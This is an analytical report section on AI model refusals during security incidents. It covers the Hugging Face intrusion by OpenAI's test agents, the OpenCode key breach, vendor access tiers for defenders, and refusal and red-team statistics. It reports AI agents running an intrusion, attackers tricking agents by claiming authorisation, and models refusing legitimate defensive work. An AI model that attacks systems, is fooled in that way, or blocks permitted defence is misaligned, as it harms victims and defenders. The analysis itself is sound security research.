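Press reports disagree about when GLM-5.2 was used. In *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, Shen (2026) writes that the model, made by Z.ai (also called Zhipu), "helped contain" the attack. In its disclosure, Hugging Face credits the model only with the forensic analysis. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) and ZenML's *LLMOps database* both place that analysis after containment.

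The logs support the later date. Responders retrieved them from the outside machine while working to stop the intrusion, so the model can't have analysed them before that work began. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, so an analysis of the whole log must have started after the attack ended. Most of that analysis probably took place between then and 16 July, when the disclosure described its results, with further work before the full timeline appeared on 27 July.

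The refusals probably came at the same stage, since Hugging Face says it tried the hosted models first when it started the log analysis. The only AI work the company describes from before containment is sorting alerts, and it doesn't name the model it used. OpenAI said in its July statement that Hugging Face's "security team and agents" detected and stopped the activity, which could mean that AI agents also helped with containment. But Hugging Face doesn't attribute any of the containment and repair steps it lists to AI.

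SANS describes the switch to GLM-5.2 as happening "mid-incident", which can still be right even if the attacker had already been cut off. An incident isn't over while nobody knows which credentials are stolen or which machines are compromised. After blocking the attacker's connection at five in the morning, the freight company would still have to find the scheduled task and warn its customers. Analysis at that stage can make the repair more complete, but it comes too late to limit what the attacker does before being cut off.

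This distinction also matters for Cisco Talos's claim that the switch delayed the response. Some delay is almost certain, because the team sent requests that failed, then had to set up another model and reroute its analysis. But the disclosure and the two summaries don't give the length of the delay, and nothing in them suggests that the agents stayed in the network longer because Claude refused. The delay Hatagale reports came from the alert that reached nobody. If responders needed the decoded logs to identify stolen credentials, the switch may have left some of them in use for longer. That would have been real harm, but Hugging Face hasn't reported it.

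Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that the company believed it had caught the attack before the humans behind it got involved, which had made it easier to defeat. A day after the article appeared, OpenAI revealed that its own test had caused the attack. Catching the attack early may well have limited the damage, but not for the reason Delangue gave, because there were no criminals waiting to take over.

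### Hours instead of days

Hugging Face estimates that AI allowed it to do in hours what would usually take days, but no second team worked through the same logs without a model for comparison. The company also does not say in its disclosure whether the hours include the failed attempts with Claude and the time needed to set up GLM-5.2.

The estimate is plausible on volume alone. Reading 17,600 actions at one a minute would take 293 hours, or more than seven working days for a team of five. An experienced team would instead write scripts to remove repeated actions and search for known patterns, then read what remained. The useful comparison is between a team with those scripts and a team that also has a model, which can't be made from the Hugging Face case.

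The time needed also depended on the question, and one important answer took much longer than a few hours. On 16 July the company had reconstructed the agents' actions but was still checking whether the attack had affected any customer's or partner's data. The full answer came in the report of 27 July, two weeks after the attack ended.

The accuracy of the analysis is even harder to assess, because a real intrusion has no answer key like that of a benchmark such as SecRespond. The disclosure refers to a "full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events, but also to "tens of thousands" of automated actions, and the later report says that responders recovered only some of the agents' logs. The timeline would omit any actions that left no trace in the recovered logs, however well the model analyzed those logs.

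Outside experts have checked at least part of the account. Hugging Face brought in forensic specialists, and OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike to validate its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' systems. These checks concern the events, not how much of the evidence GLM-5.2 found or how many mistakes it made. Two days after the timeline appeared, Hugging Face updated it to clarify that Modal's infrastructure was not compromised and that the agents had used a Modal customer's unprotected application.

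The case is therefore strong evidence that a current open-weight model can do useful forensic work on a large and deliberately obscured log. It doesn't show how much faster or more accurate the team was than with scripts alone. It also can't show whether GLM-5.2 did better or worse than Claude would have if it hadn't refused, since Claude never completed the same work.

### A model ready before the incident

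Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model they can run on their own machines "vetted and ready before an incident", both to avoid refusals and to keep the attacker's data and any stolen credentials inside the organisation. It adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and says it has shared its experience with the providers.

Delangue went further than his company's disclosure, telling Forlini that responders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious files or get their accounts flagged during an active incident, and that open models let them work without asking permission. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing and using open models, so his general claim calls for some caution. The reported refusals are more credible because they match what researchers have found in tests of the same model families. People also cited the refusals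 in a wider political dispute over safeguards and open-weight models.

The disclosure contrasts a defender blocked by safeguards with an attacker assumed to be using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The attackers were in fact a developer's own models, which it was running with reduced safeguards for a test. The case therefore isn't evidence that criminals can easily get around the safeguards on hosted models, although other evidence may show that they can.

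Other commentators mostly agree with the practical advice. SANS argues that a procedure for requesting an exception from a provider can't replace a model the team has already tested. noze recommends that the incident response plan name the model responders will use if the usual one refuses. Both recommendations seem reasonable even for a team that has had no trouble so far, because Hugging Face didn't anticipate the problem either.

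Following the advice would be harder for most companies than it was for Hugging Face. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* points out that a company whose business is hosting models already has the hardware and engineers to install one at short notice. The freight company probably has neither. It could run an open-weight model on a rented server, but it would have to arrange this before an attack, and the case files would leave its own systems. TechTrenches adds that breaches often happen in the middle of the night, so a model that only one engineer can reach from a single laptop won't be enough.

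Vetting a model should include checking whether its findings are accurate as well as whether it answers. A team could give it the logs of an old incident with a known outcome, with some commands scrambled as they were in this intrusion, and compare its findings with those of the original investigation. The Hugging Face logs also contained long passages of the agents' reasoning. Such text could mislead a model, as planted text did in OpenSec, so the test logs should include some.

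Hatagale suggests also using the published replay to test detection. A security team would run the attack's steps against its own monitoring and note which action first triggers an alert, and whether ordinary work triggers the same alert. The public version shows only representative commands, with names and technical indicators removed, so the team would first have to recreate realistic logs. The team could also check whether the alert reaches someone on a Saturday night.

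A team would need to repeat such rehearsals fairly often. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June, so any plan Hugging Face had written in May would have named an older model.

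## The OpenCode breach and special access for defenders

Hugging Face got around model refusals by running an open-weight model on its own machines. In October 2026, OpenCode, another company under attack, got around them through special access from OpenAI. OpenCode makes an open-source coding agent, which SecRespond had used as its harness. Dax Raad, one of OpenCode's founders, said that AI models "did quite a bit and then started refusing" until the company got Daybreak Blue, a level of access with looser safeguards that OpenAI gives to defenders it has vetted.

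### What OpenCode has disclosed

On the night of 16 October, an intruder got into an old OpenCode system, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) quotes an email in which the company told users it was already shutting this system down.

The breach affected OpenCode Console, an optional online service for teams. A team saves its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key in Console, which uses the key to pass on requests, so team members can use the models without seeing the key. OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users and that their keys "may have been exposed", but it did not say how many people that was. The coding agent on a user's own computer stores its keys on that computer and was not involved.

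Anyone with a copy of such a key can run up charges on the owner's account until the provider cancels the key. Deleting the key from Console doesn't cancel it, and a Console spending limit doesn't apply to requests that bypass Console, so OpenCode couldn't contain the damage alone. *Хакери зламали інструмент для кодування штучного інтелекту OpenCode* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they believed the breach had exposed, and that OpenAI worked with OpenCode to refund its customers. Users reported unauthorised charges ranging from about €200 to $1,700.

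Cancelling the keys was the most urgent step, and it didn't require a language model. A model might have helped work out how the intruder got in and which keys the old system held, but it isn't clear what OpenCode used its models for.

The company also described the breach as part of a "large-scale distillation attack". Distillation here means training a rival model on huge numbers of another model's answers, and stolen keys make those answers cheaper to collect. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's reporting, notes that sceptics saw an ordinary theft of keys and no proof of distillation. Criminals also resell stolen keys.

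The evidence about refusals is thin, because it comes from short public posts and OpenCode hasn't published a forensic report like Hugging Face's. Raad doesn't say which models refused, which requests they refused or how much time was lost. The remark is consistent with Saebo and colleagues' finding that some models refuse only after working for a long time. It doesn't show that the refusals helped the attackers, or that Daybreak Blue alone solved the problem, since a refused request sometimes succeeds on a second attempt. Сизов concludes that companies without verified access struggle to defend themselves against large AI-driven attacks, but one incident is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

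On 17 October OpenCode described the incident as ongoing, and the next day Raad wrote that attackers had been trying to get into its systems for 48 hours. If models refused OpenCode's requests during those two days, this is a rare public example of models refusing a defender while the attackers were still active. The models that refused Hugging Face probably did so after its team had cut the attackers off.

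### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, treats the filters around a model differently from refusals by the model itself. It has had two tiers since August 2026, when OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced them. Many defenders were facing high refusal rates at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis. At launch, it removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model could still refuse. Daybreak Red is for people who test systems by attacking them, and it adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less.

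OpenAI measured how often each option completed requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol refused, both with and without Blue, to write a Mac program that decrypts a browser's saved cookies without triggering a permission prompt.

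A responder who finds such a program on a laptop needs to understand it, not write one. OpenAI's figures are therefore weak evidence of how much Blue helps during an incident, and OpenAI gives no completion rate for incident response. Kassianik and colleagues saw a far bigger change on their attack exercises when OpenAI verified their account in July, before the current tiers existed. The effect of verification evidently depends heavily on the task and on how the request reaches the model.

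It also depends on the model. The table follows the list that OpenAI published at the end of November:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
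| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A team with Blue must therefore choose between OpenAI's newest models and looser safeguards. The choice may not matter for some tasks, since in Saebo and colleagues' test GPT-6 Astra hardly ever refused to explain a software flaw.

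An individual applicant for Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check, and sign in with a physical security key. Individuals can't apply for Red. An organisation must fill in a form and prove that it is a real business, and OpenAI then assesses its eligibility. OpenAI states that a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee approval, and that approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They must also follow its usage policies and may not offer the access to customers.

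OpenAI's guides give no target time for a decision. Approval alone doesn't turn on access, because the controls start switched off. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an administrator has to enable Daybreak for the right people or project, and the change takes effect within about 10 to 15 minutes. People who use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through a ChatGPT account must then turn on Daybreak themselves before sending a request.

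### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic runs a similar scheme with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
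| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Most responders would need only Defense Access. Applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they meet security requirements. For Red Team Access, a company's own testers must provide further proof, such as professional certificates or a redacted report from an earlier test. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

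Some activities are off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic (2026) also told an applicant by email in September that it would continue to block ransomware development whatever the applicant's status. These limits shouldn't stop a responder from examining ransomware, since malware analysis is a stated use of Defense Access. But the filter has to distinguish analyzing ransomware from developing it, and Anthropic warns that it may block permitted work even for approved users.

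The scheme covers Claude Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models. Claude Fable isn't on the list, and wasn't before October either. That may explain why safeguards blocked most of Cisco Talos's attempts with Fable even though Talos had verified access. A team that applies should check that the scheme covers the model it plans to use.

Anthropic can turn an organisation down for reasons unrelated to its honesty. The reasons it listed in October include the legal environment where the organisation works and the risk that somebody could force the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

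### Waiting for approval during an attack

The quickest approval on record took three hours. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Anthropic's safeguards blocked in the morning and the company approved that afternoon. It suggests that early applicants did well if they had a public record, such as published research or credit for finding flaws. Anthropic's target turnaround for ordinary applicants has changed. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* gave it as two business days, the October version of the scheme as seven, and the current version as two days for Defense Access.

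None of these would protect the freight company's contracts, which the attacker copies within two hours. But an incident lasts much longer than that. Hugging Face's responders were still reconstructing the attack three days after they had cut it off, and attackers kept trying to get into OpenCode's systems for at least two days. An approval that takes two days could still arrive in time to help find the scheduled task.

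A breach also makes it harder to apply. Only a senior administrator of the company's Anthropic account can apply for the organisation, and that person is likely to be busy. To get Defense Access, the company has to confirm that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its access keys at least every seven days. The freight company, whose attacker got in with one stolen password, probably couldn't honestly confirm this. OpenAI emails its request for business documents to a named contact, whose inbox the attacker may be able to read.

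Both companies known to have received OpenAI's special access during an incident were already in direct contact with OpenAI. Hugging Face was investigating an attack by OpenAI's own models, and OpenCode was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to deal with the stolen keys. Their experience is a poor guide to how quickly a company without such contacts would get an answer.

A smaller company might do better to hire a specialist who already has access, but the specialist needs permission to use the model for clients. Anthropic's ordinary approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a security firm must get each service it offers clients approved separately, which Anthropic aims to do in about a week. The client receives the finished work but doesn't use the model directly. OpenAI has a partner scheme for the same purpose, which it expanded in August (*Putting frontier cyber models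 in more trusted hands*, 2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* mentions more than 35 partner products and services. When the freight company chooses an incident-response firm, it could ask which models the firm may use on clients' systems and what the firm does if a model refuses a request.

### Refusals after approval

*Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (InternetUA, July 2026) reported complaints from security professionals that models treated even verified users inconsistently. They said the same request could get a detailed answer one day, a shortened one on another and a refusal on a third.

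The article gives no count of such cases, and the complaints predate the current tiers of both schemes. They also come mostly from people who look for flaws and build exploits, work that providers restrict more tightly than reading logs. Some variation is normal, but that doesn't help a responder who needs an answer now. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, argues in the article that blocking exploit work also hurts defence, because it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. Without that check, a team may rush to repair a flaw that nobody could reach before fixing a worse one.

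Wrong settings can now produce the same symptom. A request gets OpenAI's standard safeguards if someone forgets to turn Daybreak on, uses a key from the wrong project or picks a model that Blue doesn't cover. OpenAI's onboarding guide therefore includes a test request that asks for a working demonstration of a published software flaw on the user's own machine. Running such a test lets a team find a wrong setting before an incident.

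Defenders can also lose access. OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access after a technical error in its verification process and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. A user who loses every security key and has to use a recovery code must wait 48 hours to get back into the account. Both companies let users report mistaken refusals, but neither promises to reply quickly enough to help in an emergency.

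### The case for a local fallback

Bianco, of Cisco Talos, thinks that defenders should not depend on a provider's permission. He calls his goal "operational sovereignty", meaning that the security team has the final say over what its AI may do. A team can achieve this by keeping a substitute ready for when its model refuses, or by using a model that doesn't refuse. He argues that refusals slow defenders down, while attackers can download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 and remove its safety training if it still refuses too often. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* makes a similar point, that refusals restrict only the people who follow the rules.

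Bianco adds that defenders now have less reason to accept refusals. They once did so because hosted models reasoned much better, but he believes open-weight models have closed most of that gap. The evidence partly supports him. GLM-5.1 came close to the best Claude models in SecRespond, and GLM-5.2 did useful work for Hugging Face. But the UK AI Security Institute found leading Chinese models several months behind on cyber tasks, which is a long time at the current pace of progress. An open-weight model can still be a useful fallback without matching the best hosted model, since it only has to do better than one that has refused.

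Cost and skill are the larger obstacles. Bianco himself accepts that building and running the most capable models in-house is unrealistic for most security teams. Smaller models run on ordinary hardware, but slowly. In wren.wtf's *Stop Using OpenCode*, a developer describes using a 27-billion-parameter model on an Apple M4 Max chip. It wrote at a usable speed, but could take ten minutes to start answering when it had to reread a long conversation. The developer blames OpenCode for forcing more rereading than necessary, so a better harness would help. But an investigation consists largely of long inputs, and a ten-minute wait after every few log searches would use up much of the night.

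More powerful hardware would shorten the wait, but it might sit idle between incidents. Staff would also have to install updates, connect the model to the logs, and check its answers against old cases. A large bank can spread these costs over daily use, but the freight company would be paying for something it might use once in five years. An untested model that nobody remembers how to start would also be a poor fallback.

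Confidentiality is a stronger reason to run a model locally. Verified access doesn't keep a defender's data confidential and can make the problem worse. Anthropic normally requires participants in its scheme to let it retain their data so it can monitor for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. OpenAI customers who want none of their data stored have to arrange that separately. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense, a company that deals in software flaws, told InternetUA that his colleagues mainly use hosted models to take programs apart, but search for flaws and write exploits on local systems so that the results don't leave the company.

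Responders could divide their work in the same way. They could remove the names and passwords from a single suspicious command and have a hosted model explain it, while a local model searches the complete logs. They would need to be careful about what they send to the hosted model, because a stolen password can appear in an otherwise ordinary log entry.

Bianco's other recommendation, to track how often models refuse, is easy enough for any team to follow. The record would be more useful if it included the task, the model, whether special access was on, and how long the team took to get an answer another way. The team could then also see whether a better approval, a different model or just a corrected setting would remove most of the delay.

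### What safeguards prevent

The case for safeguards is that attackers can use the same help. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that people who learn a dangerous skill usually also learn a professional code. Many doctors know how to poison someone without leaving a trace, but few commit murder. AI can give the ability to people without that training. On this view, safeguards matter most for people who couldn't carry out an attack without AI.

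In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) measured how well safeguards prevent cyber misuse. In September 2026, they and their colleagues at Scale AI sent six models 1,849 prompts written by people trying to get help with an attack. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and used 20 tactics to get a model to comply. A model judge counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

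| Model | Share of prompts with a violation | Number of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Leading open-weight model | 44% | About 814 |
| Each closed frontier model | Under 16% | Under 296 |
| The two best closed models | Under 1% | At most 18 |

This is strong evidence that providers' safeguards stop most direct requests of this kind. It also shows that they differ greatly between providers, since the best closed models may have produced far fewer violations than the weakest one. Scale AI sells this kind of testing to AI developers, so it benefits from showing that safeguards need testing, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap between open and closed models.

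The scores don't measure how much harm the answers could do. Every prompt was a single message, whereas real attackers can divide a job into innocent-looking parts and let a coding agent test its own work. The scoring didn't require working code, and a model judge can mistake confident nonsense for a usable method. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as agents and having security experts examine the results.

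The test also can't show how much the low rates hinder defenders, because it contained only misuse prompts. Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, and they describe writing four versions of one topic to check that a model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. But they don't report how often these six models refused legitimate requests. Saebo and colleagues measured both kinds of error on other tasks, and none of their models was good at telling safer demonstrations from riskier ones.

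A provider can cite the 44% figure as evidence of what its safeguards prevent, while Bianco can cite it as evidence that an attacker who gets a refusal can go elsewhere. Oathout and colleagues agree with Bianco on this point, writing that a model that won't tell a developer how to scan a network "protects no one". The disagreement is therefore about how many would-be attackers give up or fail when the best model refuses them.

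### Whom restrictions delay

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this question mathematically. It deals with a developer's choice between restricting a powerful model and releasing its weights, but the same reasoning applies to safeguards. A restriction delays a group only until it finds an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years and the chance of still having none after t years is e^(−λt). That chance is also the share of the model's usefulness that an open release would have added for the group by then.

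The table applies Commey's illustrative rates over one year:

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Chance of no substitute after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Very long | Nearly 100% |

With these rates, restriction holds back ordinary defenders more than sophisticated attackers, as Bianco fears. It holds back opportunistic attackers most of all, the group Schneier worries about. Which effect matters more depends on how much damage each group does and how much a capable model helps defenders. Commey compares four policies, from tight control to nearly unrestricted release, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

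The rates are assumptions, and the last one now looks doubtful. Anyone who can rent a server can use GLM-5.2, so an opportunistic attacker no longer has to wait years for a substitute. Some attackers will still give up after a refusal or lack the skill to set up another model. Many participants in RAND's trial met refusals, but the trial didn't compare the same models with and without safeguards, and nobody appears to have measured how many attackers a refusal stops.

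Providers also face pressure from governments. According to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, the US government put export controls on Claude Mythos and Fable in June 2026, partly because of a report that people could bypass the models' safeguards. If a provider loosened its filters for everyone so that defenders got fewer refusals, similar controls could stop it from serving many of those defenders.

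### Telling defenders from attackers

Verified access is meant to avoid this choice, but it works only if the provider's checks work. A user's claim to be authorised is clearly not enough. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes a campaign in which attackers presented real break-ins to AI agents as authorised tests. The studies of refusals also found that stating permission in a prompt didn't reliably help honest users.

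Passports and business records are much harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt, and checking them identifies someone to pursue if something goes wrong. But the check only establishes who the applicant is. An approved employee can still ask the model to examine a server they have no right to touch. The providers try to address this with monitoring, which is why Anthropic wants to keep users' data. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

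The checks can also reject legitimate defenders. A capable volunteer in an unsupported country, or a small company with no public record of security work, may look less trustworthy on paper than a well-documented firm with a dishonest employee. Neither provider's guidance gives the number of defenders turned away or the number of approved users later caught misusing their access, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the verification is.

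Attackers can also skip verification by stealing access from somebody who has it, even an organisation the provider has good reason to trust. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that thieves used keys belonging to METR, which tests models before their release, and that nobody noticed for weeks.

The OpenCode breach is a similar warning. No public evidence shows that any of the exposed keys carried special access, but a key from a project with Daybreak enabled could give a thief looser safeguards as well as free use of the model. OpenAI reduces this risk for GPT-6 Cyber by accepting requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered, but its onboarding guide doesn't list that requirement for any other model. Anthropic currently limits Defense Access keys to seven days and will stop accepting them on 15 December 2026, in favour of short-lived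 credentials. After that date, a saved key stolen from a service like Console could not unlock Anthropic's special access.
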